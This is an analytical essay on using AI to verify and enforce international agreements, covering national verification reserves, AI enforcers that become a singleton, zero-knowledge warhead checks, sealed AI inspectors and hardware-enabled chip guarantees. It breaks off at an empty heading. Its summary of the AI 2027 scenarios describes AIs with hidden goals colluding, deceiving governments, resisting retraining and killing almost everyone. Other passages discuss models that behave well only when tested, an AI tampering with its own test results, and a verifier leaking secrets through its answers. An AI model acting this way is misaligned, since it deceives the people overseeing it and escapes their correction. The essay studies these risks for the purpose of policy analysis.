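*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes verifying the old limits from space. Each side would open chosen missile silos when the other's satellites passed over, and paint identifying codes on mobile launchers and bombers. AI would count aircraft in radar images and flag unusual activity around warhead stores. The host state could also make traffic easier to see by laying metal chains across the access roads, because passing trucks would visibly move the chains.

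Satellite monitoring would miss small violations. A satellite could count the warheads on an exposed missile but not tell real ones from decoys, and it could easily miss the movement of a few weapons. One commercial image was not clear enough to show whether a submarine's open tubes held missiles or only protective seals, though military satellites take sharper images.

The proposal would replace inspectors but leave each government to judge the evidence for itself. It could therefore preserve national verification capacity better than a shared AI verifier would, if each state kept analysts who could check the software's counts. It would do little to preserve inspectors' skills. Two former heads of the American inspection agency argued in Defense One's *Don't Let On-Site Inspections Go Extinct* (2020) that counting deployed warheads requires people on the ground, and that inspectors' expertise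 would be hard to rebuild.

### Two states that did leave

Britain and North Korea both left major international arrangements, at very different costs.

Britain had let the European Commission negotiate its trade deals since 1973, and when it voted to leave the European Union in 2016 it had few experienced trade negotiators of its own. It set up a new trade department within weeks and hired a New Zealander as its chief negotiator. This is a fairly clear case of a capable state letting a skill decline because a shared body was doing the work.

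The closest parallel to an AI verifier is Euratom, the European nuclear body, whose inspectors checked that civil nuclear material in Britain stayed in civil use. In January 2017 the British government announced that it would leave Euratom as well as the European Union, and Britain's own nuclear regulator took over the checks at the end of 2020. Britain also needed a new agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and new or revised nuclear trade agreements with the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, because the old ones had relied on Euratom. Linked agreements like these would make an AI verifier harder to leave.

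Britain has not replaced everything the EU provided. It planned its own safety mark for manufactured goods, postponed it several times, and in 2023 decided to keep accepting the European mark indefinitely for most products. It also lost access to the EU's chemicals database, and has repeatedly postponed the deadline for companies to resubmit the data.

North Korea had much less to replace than Britain. It had no inspectorate to build, because the agency's inspectors had been checking North Korea on behalf of others. After suspending its first withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, it expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced the next month that it would leave the treaty the following day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day in 1993. The other members have never formally agreed on whether it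 left, and its exit was legally much messier than Britain's. The most severe consequences were sanctions, mostly imposed after its first nuclear test in 2006.

A state leaving an AI verifier might face both kinds of cost without two advantages Britain had when it left the EU. European bodies kept working for Britain during an eleven-month transition, but a hostile rival would have little reason to offer one. Britain can also keep accepting a European safety mark without anyone's permission, whereas a verifier could stop sending its findings to a state that had left.

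Rebuilding times vary widely. Devices to measure a weapon's radiation may need another five to ten years of development, according to HSToday's summary of *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), an audit by the US government's GAO. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) reports that scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that went into the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring system.

| Capacity | Starting point | Time needed |
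|---|---|---|
| American inspections under New START | Staff still in place after a 14-month gap | Ready within months |
| British checks on civil nuclear material | Euratom inspectors had done the checking | About four years |
| Devices to measure warheads' radiation | Unfinished technology | Five to ten more years |
| Monitoring concepts for a nuclear test ban | Experts from many countries, no agreed system | Two decades |

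On this evidence, the eight years in the example would be too pessimistic for a state that still had trained staff. Eight years could be about right for a state that had to develop new technology, which might be necessary if the AI verifier had always used methods that no national team had learned.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that incremental progress in AI could erode people's influence over the economy, culture and the state until it amounted to an existential catastrophe, even without a sudden breakthrough or openly hostile AI. In this account, institutions serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep their cooperation, but their refusal matters less if AI does their jobs. Competition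 pushes states to replace people with AI, because a state that keeps people in these roles may fall behind one that does not.

By inference, the point about dependence also applies to brokers. An AI verifier with its own sensors would need less from its members than the UN's inspectors in Iraq did, so a member's refusal to cooperate would harm it less. States could therefore lose their influence within the arrangement while also losing their ability to leave it.

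*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because a society in which millions were losing work and influence might restrict AI or become too unstable to keep building it.

States may also be less likely than a scattered public to lose influence to AI brokers without noticing, because governments employ people to watch their rivals. Those people would probably object to being replaced. Kulveit and colleagues do not consider such a loss of influence inevitable either, though they think preventing it would take substantial research, regulation and international coordination.

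### Great powers keep duplicates

Where security is at stake, large states have usually paid for their own version of a service they could get from others. The American GPS system is free for anyone to use, yet Russia, China and the European Union each run their own satellite positioning system. Russia and China have also built alternatives to SWIFT. The United States operates its own sensors for detecting nuclear tests alongside the international network. Even International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence services to find secret sites, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023).

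This capacity outlasted the inspections. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the State Department could still say with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. Washington and Beijing would presumably keep watching each other's data centres in the same way, whatever a joint verifier reported. National monitoring budgets are therefore least likely to shrink in the states that matter most, and more likely to shrink in middle-sized states with few satellites.

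But duplicates of this kind mostly monitor from outside. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, judges that the United States and Russia can probably still count each other's missiles, launchers and bombers fairly well, but will grow less confident about deployed warheads without inspections and notifications. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre and help estimate its power use, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model. Only access to the site or its records would settle that, and access depends on the rival's permission. No amount of spending can replace that permission, so even a superpower would lose some ability to check on its rivals if it left.

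### What a minimum reserve would contain

A reserve is the smallest national capacity from which a state could resume its own verification quickly. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) lists what a government needs before negotiations begin: trained people, organizational routines and professional relationships. The rough estimate below shows a reserve for one agreement on AI training, using invented staff numbers.

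| Component | Staff | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Two inspection teams | 20 | Visit sites, or practise on domestic ones |
| Analysts of satellite images, electricity use and chip sales | 20 | Find data centres and estimate their capacity |
| Engineers | 15 | Read raw logs and test the verifier's software |
| Negotiators, lawyers and interpreters | 10 | Raise complaints and draft a replacement agreement |
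| Records and exercise staff | 5 | Keep copies of the evidence and organize drills |

A staff of 70 would cost $21 million a year at $300,000 each. If images and computing cost about as much, the total would be a little over $40 million a year, not counting the satellites that large powers already have. Some of the work can be cheap. In 2021, researchers using open sources discovered 320 new missile silos in China (Korda 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*).

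The reserve would need real work to stay useful. The verifier could send the national team the raw evidence from a sample of cases, and the team could reach its own finding before seeing the official one. This would keep the team in practice and might also expose errors in the verifier. It would work only if the agreement gave members the raw evidence, and states that wanted to protect their secrets might refuse that.

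A finance ministry could still find the reserve hard to justify if it counted only the savings from an easier exit. Suppose the reserve costs 1 unit a year and cuts the rebuilding time in the earlier example from eight years to two, reducing the cost of leaving from 40 units to 10. Over 20 years, the state pays 20 units for the reserve. If officials put the chance of leaving at one in ten, they would expect to save only 3 units and would close the team. But the reserve can also benefit a state that stays, because it lowers the most the state would tolerate before leaving from 2 units a year to 0.5. If the verifier's controller would otherwise have pushed the state to its limit, the reserve saves 1.5 units a year for a cost of 1, even if the state never leaves.

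## Would deals enforced by AI lead to a single world power?

States could slide into dependence on an AI verifier by cutting their own staff, but they might also bind themselves on purpose. Some people who think about advanced AI expect rival powers to build an AI that can hold them to their promises and to end up, agreement by agreement, under a singleton. The argument has five steps:

1. War is costly, so some settlement is better for both sides than fighting.
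2. States miss such settlements because they hide facts from each other and cannot bind themselves to keep promises.
3. A capable AI could find out the facts and enforce the promises.
4. Leaders would trust it enough to let it.
5. Small agreements would work so well that states would extend them until one system held all the force that matters.

The first two steps come from an established theory of war. The other three are predictions about AI, and nobody can test them yet.

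### Why states fight when a deal would be better

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that fighting destroys things both sides value. Both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever a war would eventually settle, and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. The lack of a world government explains why states are able to fight, but not why they choose something so destructive.

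A simple model from *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows the range of deals that two states would both prefer to war. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory that yields 100 units a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of its value, and the winner would take the rest. If A has a 70% chance of winning, war is worth an average of 56 units a year to A and 24 to B. Any division that gives A between 56 and 76 units a year would therefore be better for both than war.

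Fearon gives two main reasons why states miss such deals. One is private information, since each side gains by exaggerating its strength and resolve. The other is the commitment problem, in which a state may be unable to make a believable promise because it would later gain by breaking it. He is less convinced by a third reason, that some prizes cannot be divided, because states can usually take turns, draw lots or add payments. Powell treats the third reason as a commitment problem too, since the side that lost the draw could still go to war.

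### The promise a rising state cannot make

The commitment problem is worst when power is shifting. Suppose B is growing fast, so that A's chance of winning will drop from 70% to 30% next year and stay there. Over eleven years, fighting now is worth 616 units to A (56 a year). If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most 100 units this year. In each later year, B could expect 56 from a war, so A can get at most 44. Peace is therefore worth at most 540 units to A, which is less than the 616 from fighting now, so A attacks.

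Yet both would gain from a promise by B to leave A 60 units every year. A would receive 660 over the eleven years, and B would receive 440, compared with the 264 it can expect from war. B would happily make this promise, but A knows that by next year B would be strong enough to break it.

A slower shift would be much less dangerous. If A's chance fell only to 66% next year, B could keep the peace for a year by giving A all 100 units for that year. A could still fight afterwards for about 53 units a year, so waiting would be worth 628 in total, compared with 616 for fighting now. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power are a common factor in preventive wars, attacks meant to gain a first-strike advantage, and disputes over territory that would strengthen whoever held it.

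An enforcer could make B's promise believable without being stronger than B. Under the promise, B keeps 40 units a year. If B broke it, B could gain another 36 by pushing A down to 24, which is what war would then be worth to A. A body that could reliably deprive B of more than 36 units a year, perhaps by cutting off its supply of AI chips, would remove B's reason to cheat.

### From an enforcer to a singleton

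Inside a country, people can sign contracts with strangers because courts will punish anyone who breaks them. States have occasionally created an enforcer above themselves, as the American states did when they gave a federal government control of the army. Rival great powers have never had a body they would all trust with that much force. An AI might be more trustworthy than any human institution, because its builders could test it in thousands of simulated crises and fix its instructions so that they stayed the same when staff changed.

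Leaders might find it easier to trust such an AI than today's politics suggests. By the time one existed, governments might already rely on AI to run much of their armies and economies, and those same systems would be recommending the deal. A leader would only need to believe that the deal was better than the alternative, even without trusting the AI completely.

The savings from disarmament could then push states towards broader agreements. Powell describes how the cost of deterrence can itself cause war. In the example, suppose A and B each spend 12 units a year on weapons, and a war would end this expense by eliminating one of them. Peace would leave 76 units a year to divide and war would leave 80, so no peaceful division could satisfy both. An enforcer that let both sides disarm would restore the full 100. Once it had enforced disarmament for one kind of weapon, the states would have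 a similar reason to let it do so for the next. If they continued through every kind, a single system that does not age would hold all the serious military power and have no rival.

### Earlier versions of the idea

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton by its ability to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and its ability to control the major features of its domain, "including taxation and territorial allocation". A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforce on one another, if the code is detailed enough to coordinate the world.

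Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He pointed to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international bodies. He also expected support for a singleton to grow if problems such as arms races became more pressing and only a singleton could solve them. The trend is weak evidence, since political units have also broken up. The United Nations has grown from 51 founding members to 193, largely because empires dissolved.

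Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) is about how long such an order could last. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It argues that people with AGI could build an institution that pursued a fixed set of goals for millions of years, provided that most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. One example it gives of such a goal is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

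*AGI and Lock-in* proposes fairly concrete ways for the institution to preserve its goals. Digital error correction would keep the text of the goals intact, and copies in many places would survive any local disaster. To decide a hard case, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, which would have had no chance to drift, or put the case to many copies with slightly different experience and follow the majority. The paper claims that all this would be feasible, but mostly leaves aside whether anyone would do it.

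### Consensus-1

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an AI enforcer. It follows two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, and has two endings. In both, the two countries' AIs design a new AI called Consensus-1 to keep the peace.

In the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, both countries' AIs secretly pursue their own goals. In 2029 they propose to replace themselves with a successor that they say will want America and China to flourish, and the governments agree. It actually serves the two AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

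The other ending begins with a failed human negotiation. In December 2027 diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate. Their engineers think verification could work, but neither government is convinced that it can guarantee the other's honesty, and neither wants to be seen giving in. Seven months later the Chinese AI secretly contacts the American one, admits it cares nothing for China, and offers a deal. The two divide outer space between them and write a public peace treaty as a decoy. Consensus-1 will enforce both agreements, whatever orders it later receives.

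The two countries bind themselves to the treaty by replacing their chips, at the same pace, with ones that can run only AIs that follow it. If one country broke the agreement when 30% of its chips had been replaced, it would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. The arrangement would also work despite some cheating, because a country's new systems would help find any data centres it had hidden.

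A third version appears in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a loose sequel from 2026. In it, three AIs make the deal after an Iranian drone attack on a data centre and Russian and Chinese nuclear threats. Making enough of the new chips takes nearly a year, so governments first enforce the treaty more crudely, by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing and cutting the fast cables between the remaining chips.

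| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers of Consensus-1 | An American and a Chinese AI, both with hidden goals | An AI loyal to its American overseers and a disloyal Chinese one | One AI loyal to the United States and two disloyal ones |
| What governments believe | It will help both countries flourish | China believes in the peace treaty; the White House knows the real terms | Only top US officials know the real terms |
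| Real terms | A compromise between the two AIs | Most of space for the American AI, the rest for the Chinese one | A quarter of space for the loyal AI, three-quarters for the others |
| Outcome for people | Nearly all die | A world government under American control | A world government led by the United States |

In all three stories Consensus-1 succeeds in binding its makers. The danger comes from its terms, which most governments have misunderstood.

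### What a scenario can prove

The 2026 scenario arrives at Consensus-1 again, which surprised its author. He had tried one ending without it and another in which it enforced a treaty that served many nations, but both "ran into various problems". Because he took the idea from *AI 2027*, he does not know whether this result reveals something about the world or only the limits of his imagination. For the same reason, the two scenarios are not independent evidence.

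Other choices also favoured the deal. The AI Futures Project considers it plausible that the treaty would collapse into a world war, and the author followed the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the group, found the move from crisis to grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. *AI 2027* compares predicting the strategy of superhuman AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It also says that its slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

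A scenario can show that a series of events is coherent, and writing one can expose a missing step, such as the months needed to make the chips. But coherence doesn't make the events likely, and a detailed story tends to feel more probable than it is. If each of the last four of the argument's five steps had an 80% chance of being true, given that the steps before it were true, the chance that all four were true would be 41%.

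### Would war come first?

AI might be able to enforce deals between states, but it could also cause the rapid shifts in power that make promises worthless. AI development is already speeding up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a leading American AI company, was developing its systems twice as fast in November 2026 as a year earlier, although its chief executive had called for a slowdown. If a lead in AI can become a military lead within a year, the example in which A attacks becomes more realistic.

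In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same theory to a conflict between people and AI systems. He argues that if AI's abilities grew quickly and in sudden jumps, it would be harder to judge the other side's strength and to strike a lasting bargain. He proposes capping improvements in AI. Both points probably also apply to rival states that depend on AI for their strength.

Supporters of the argument can reply that danger also makes states more willing to negotiate. A state about to fall behind has good reason to accept terms, and the leader may prefer a generous settlement to the risk of an attack. But willingness to negotiate does not solve a commitment problem. In the example, B is already willing to offer A 60 units a year, and A attacks because it cannot rely on the offer. *AI 2027* itself lists ["war, a deal, or effective surrender"] as the three ways the race could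 end.

An AI enforcer would also take time to build, and the states would need protection from each other in the meantime. In the 2026 scenario, inspectors provide it by checking that most of the world's AI chips are switched off. The states therefore make and enforce a drastic agreement by ordinary means before the enforcer exists. Real governments would have to do something similar for the AI to arrive in time, and governments able to do that might need the AI less.

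Better information would not always prevent war. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. An AI that revealed each side's true aims would prevent wars that start from misjudgement, but it could also convince a government that it could not coexist with its rival.

### Who would check the enforcer?

States would need to be confident that the enforcer had no hidden goals or loyalties. The best public evidence on how well anyone can check for these today comes from outside reviews of AI companies. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that severe hidden misalignment throughout the company's models was very unlikely. (A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend.) Anthropic still raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August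 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

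An AI that could hold nuclear powers to their promises would have to be far more capable than the models METR reviewed, so nobody could take reassurance from its limited abilities. Its builders would need direct evidence about its goals, which the reviewers found lacking. Anthropic also lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than it believes. A model that knows it is being tested may behave well only for the test.

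The review was fairly light, and its conditions would not satisfy a rival state. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR later had much deeper access for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Even then, Anthropic redacted from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company wanted to avoid helping its competitors, and governments would have the same worry about each other unless they built the enforcer together and had nothing in it to hide.

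Developers and outside reviewers can also disagree about whether a model has reached a danger level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If two governments disagreed like this about an AI enforcer, they would have no higher authority to turn to.

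If states used AI to check the enforcer, they would then have to trust that check. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American diplomats offer China a set of tests for its AI. China has older models build and run the tests, and its AI passes. The Americans then ask how long that AI has been in charge of security at the data centres where the tests took place, since it could have tampered with the results.

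The main reply is that states would not need certainty. Suppose a deal is worth 60 units to a state if the enforcer is honest and nothing if it secretly serves the rival. If war is worth 56, the state should sign only if it is more than 93% sure the enforcer is honest. But if war is so destructive that it is worth only 10, and an honest deal is worth 50, the state need only be more than 20% sure. This makes it more plausible that leaders would accept an AI enforcer, but also more worrying, because governments desperate to avoid a war could reasonably accept one that was probably disloyal.

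*AGI and Lock-in* is more hopeful about the technical problem. It says researchers could probably find adequate ways to align such systems, given enough time and effort, though it does not predict that they will. If they fail and companies keep building more powerful AI anyway, it says, the likely result is rule by misaligned AI. Someone who objects to an AI enforcer therefore cannot assume that rejecting it would keep the world as it is.

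### Would states hand over everything?

States have often limited their weapons without giving them up. New START, for example, only capped American and Russian warheads, and either state could have rebuilt its forces after leaving the treaty. Rivals might similarly let an AI enforce a cap on one technology but refuse to give it control over anything else.

They would have sensible reasons to stop there. A permanent settlement makes every drafting mistake permanent, and a government cannot know what its country will want in fifty years. Optimism can also block a final deal. If A and B each expect to be stronger in ten years, and so each insists on 60 of the 100 units, no division will satisfy both. They could still agree to limit a particular weapon until then.

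The record of international organizations gives some support to this view. Hooghe and colleagues found no sign that delegating power to an organization leads states to delegate more. This evidence is limited because none of those organizations could reliably enforce a bargain against a great power. An AI that could enforce one might offer states much larger gains from each new agreement, and states that had already disarmed in one area would find it harder to refuse a deal in the next.

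### Is a treaty enforcer a singleton?

Even an AI that perfectly enforced one treaty might not fit Bostrom's definition. If it stopped every country from training models above some limit, it would still have no authority over taxes, borders, or most of what governments do. States could still quarrel about trade and fishing, and even fight small wars.

Bostrom also writes that a superintelligent singleton might act only as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", so discreetly that people hardly noticed it. It would still be a singleton if it could control taxes and territory but chose not to, because the definition depends on what the agency is able to do. A system without the means to control them would not qualify, however well it enforced its one rule.

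This distinction may be less reassuring than it seems. To enforce a treaty against the strongest states, the system would have to stop them from switching it off or building something that could defeat it. This is the first of Bostrom's two powers, and a narrow enforcer might need it as much as a world government would. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant institution could keep its position with quite limited surveillance, enough to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution of similar strength, or escaping into space. People under such a system might face few other restrictions but still have no way to remove it. By the four tests set out earlier, it would be a ruler, though only on one issue.

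Whether the AI stayed with one subject would then depend on its goals and means. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would share the habits of large human bureaucracies, including their tendency to expand. An AI with a fixed and well-understood goal might enforce its one rule for centuries and do nothing else, but if that goal turned out to be slightly wrong, nobody could correct it.

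An enforcer can be credible even if states can dismiss it, as long as no state can do so alone. A promise means little if the state that made it can switch off the enforcer. In the example, B's promise stays believable if shutting down the system requires both A and B to agree. *AGI and Lock-in* allows for institutions of this kind, which can be changed only by the decisions of certain people. Consensus-1 has no such provision in the slowdown ending, where its duty to the treaty overrides any later order or attempt to retrain it. Joint control would also have a drawback, because a state that benefited from a mistake could block its repair.

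### The case for wanting it

Some people would welcome a world with one enforcer. It could end arms races, which waste resources even when they don't lead to war and could at worst cause human extinction. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that some kinds of stability may be necessary for liberal democracy to survive in the long run. A singleton need not make everyone alike. Bostrom imagines one that deliberately keeps a variety of societies, and another whose inhabitants elect the people who run it.

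Forming a singleton by agreement may also be better than the most likely alternative, in which a country or company with a decisive lead in AI could impose one on its own terms. Bostrom suggests that a singleton created before anyone had such a lead could lead to a fairer division. Powers that can still hurt one another have to offer each other something when they negotiate.

His main worry is that if a singleton went wrong, all of civilization would go wrong with it, because there would be no outside competitors to correct it. When a single country adopts a ruinous policy, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to places that do better.

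A negotiated singleton would also reflect the interests of whoever held power when the deal was signed. If the negotiating AIs answered to a few leaders rather than to their countries, those leaders could divide the world among themselves and make the division permanent. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of officials and technology executives controls the American AI, and the scenario leaves open whether the committee would ever give up that control.

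## Can an AI verifier be kept narrow by design?

An enforcer like Consensus-1 could intervene in almost anything. States might instead try to build a verifier that can do only one small job. One method is an output restriction, a built-in limit on what the verifier can report or do. For example, it might be able to report only "compliant" or "not compliant". Nuclear scientists have worked on such limits since the 1990s, because inspectors needed to check warheads without learning how to build them.

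### A green light or a red one

Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle 100 warheads. Inspectors need to know that each container holds a real warhead, but the radiation measurements that could prove this would also reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier is a sealed instrument that takes the measurements, analyses them automatically and shows only a green or red light.

Both sides have to trust the instrument. The host, which owns the warheads, must be sure that no secrets escape. The inspectors must be sure that the light reflects a genuine measurement, which is difficult because the host usually keeps the instrument between visits. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make inspection systems more complex, which makes it harder for both sides to check them.

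Some inspection instruments check whether an item has agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. A host that knows the thresholds also knows which substitutions would pass. Other instruments compare each item with a reference warhead. This test is stricter, but the inspectors must believe the reference is genuine, so they might choose one themselves from a missile in service.

### Checking a warhead without measuring it

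A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags of 40 marbles each (an invented number) and wants to prove to Bob that the bags hold the same number without telling him what it is.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets.
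2. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to confirm that the buckets match.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair.
4. Bob counts those two buckets and accepts the proof if they match.

If the last buckets started with 7,312 marbles each, Bob counts 7,352 in each. He never learned the starting number, so he learns almost nothing about the bags from the total. If the bags did not match, Alice could rig one pair of buckets to hide the difference, but this would work only if Bob happened to leave that pair until last. The chance of that is one in ten, or one in a hundred over two rounds.

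For warheads, physicists replace the buckets with detectors in which neutrons leave countable bubbles. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) used calculations to show that such a system could detect missing material while revealing no information about the design. It works as follows:

1. In private, the host preloads two sets of detectors with a "negative" of the warhead, putting more bubbles where the warhead will block more neutrons.
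2. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the item under test.
3. A neutron beam passes through each object and adds bubbles to the detectors.
4. If the item is genuine, the negative and the new image cancel out. Every detector shows about the same total as it would have with no object in the way.

A host with a fake warhead could prepare a matching fake negative, but would have to guess where the inspector would put it. The inspector's confidence would be 50% after one round and 95% after five (Glaser 2015). Cheating could also expose secrets, because a mismatch leaves part of an image on the detectors.

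Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium. When the hidden pattern of cubes matched the reference, the seven detectors showed only the expected noise. Three altered patterns stood out. The fourth, with one steel cube replaced with an aluminium one, was harder to identify, because a genuine item would give readings that uneven about once in 77 tests. The researchers have yet to show that the method works on plutonium or uranium.

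The equipment can do little except compare two objects. Nobody could later use it to read a government's messages, but it also cannot find a warhead the host has hidden elsewhere. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes prototype software for tracking declared warheads, which uses zero-knowledge proofs to check treaty compliance without revealing sensitive operational data.

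### A sealed AI inspector

Agreements about AI raise questions that are harder to state exactly, such as whether a company's records hide a forbidden training run. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose using an AI model as the trusted third party for such tasks. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, what may go in and what may come out. Rival states might use the idea like this:

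1. Both states examine the model and its instructions and record a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The inspected state loads its records into a sealed facility with no outside connection.
3. The hardware confirms the hash, and the model reads the records.
4. A filter releases only "compliant" or "not compliant".
5. The facility erases everything the model has read or written.

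Encryption can help with erasure. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that encrypt everything in memory. The chip creates a new key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, which leaves any remaining data unreadable. Each party can verify the enclave's software for itself, but both still depend on the chip's manufacturer, which builds in the secret numbers that make the system work.

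The two states would have different things to check.

| | What the inspected state must check | What the inspecting state must check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It cannot signal secrets through its answers | It has no hidden instruction to clear the inspected state |
| Hardware | It has no transmitter, and erasure works | It runs the agreed model and releases the model's real answer |
| Inputs | Only the agreed records go in | The records are genuine and complete |

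The inputs may be the hardest part to check, and even a perfect model will give a wrong answer if it reads false records. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose tapping every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre and recording hashes of the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash, and altered data would not match. Their design needs no processor that both sides trust. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

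A state that can examine the whole model for hidden instructions can also search privately for inputs that fool it, a risk Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge with open models. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing some details of a verification system and keeping others secret. That would be difficult between two rivals, because neither would want to trust a part it could not inspect.

Shumailov and colleagues concede that their scheme offers weaker guarantees than cryptography and that engineers can so far meet only part of its requirements. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) imagine a similar "evaluations bot" that two countries would build together. They estimate that such AI systems would take one to four years to develop, but warn that models capable enough for some tasks might not be trustworthy.

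A sealed AI inspector would also be narrow in a weaker sense than a bubble detector, because the same model could read diplomatic cables or judge a border dispute if someone changed its instructions and inputs. Its limits come from the facility around it and the people who control that facility.

### What a one-word answer can carry

Suppose a verifier gives a yes-or-no answer about each of 200 sites every month. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so a year's answers carry at most 2,400 bits. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, so stealing it through these answers would take more than 3 billion years.

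Short secrets are easier to leak. Two months of answers could encode a 256-bit encryption key, but about half of them would have to be "no", and somebody would notice. If only two false "no" answers a month could pass without suspicion, their placement could encode about 14 bits a month, or 172 a year. The facility would also have to release its answers at fixed times, because delays can carry information too.

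But even a verifier with a small output can be powerful, because a single false "no" could start a crisis. If it checks compliant sites 2,400 times a year and wrongly answers "no" once in 1,000 times, it will produce an average of 2.4 false alarms a year, with a 91% chance of at least one. If there is also one real violation a year and the verifier has a 90% chance of catching it, only about 27% of its "no" answers will be correct.

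A government that received a "no" would have little evidence to judge it by, because the restriction that protects its rival's secrets also hides the reasons for the answer. The test-ban organization gives governments its raw data and leaves the final judgement to them. A verifier that gives only one-word answers would in practice make that judgement itself, unless the agreement added another step.

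Repeating an AI model's check of a company's records would not necessarily help, because a model that misunderstood the records once could easily misunderstand them again. Repetition makes mistakes less likely in the warhead protocol because each round has new random choices and new measurement noise.

Baker and colleagues note that states could also respond to an ambiguous finding by asking for clarification, investigating the site, demanding a more intrusive check or a temporary pause, or imposing a partial penalty. A closer investigation would give people more evidence but might expose more secrets. The parties could therefore keep one-word answers for routine cases and agree beforehand on how much more to reveal in a dispute.

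### Chips that report and chips that block

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would put the verifier next to the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure containing an AI chip and a second chip, called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could produce signed evidence of what the AI chip had done, such as how much computing a training run had used.

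The guarantee processor's built-in software could also enforce rules by blocking forbidden work. Enforcement is an optional setting, so a state that installed these chips only for reporting might already have most of the equipment needed for enforcement.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares verification-based and ruleset-based agreements. In the first, chips provide evidence and governments decide how to respond. In the second, the chips block any computation that breaks the current rules, which authorized parties can update.

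Updates make mission creep much easier. The authorized parties can extend a ruleset just by signing a new file, whereas extending a warhead inspection to a new kind of object may require engineers to design new equipment and inspectors to get new access. The parties could turn a limit on the size of training runs into a ban on certain kinds of data, using the same chips and without visiting any site.

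### Who would sign the updates?

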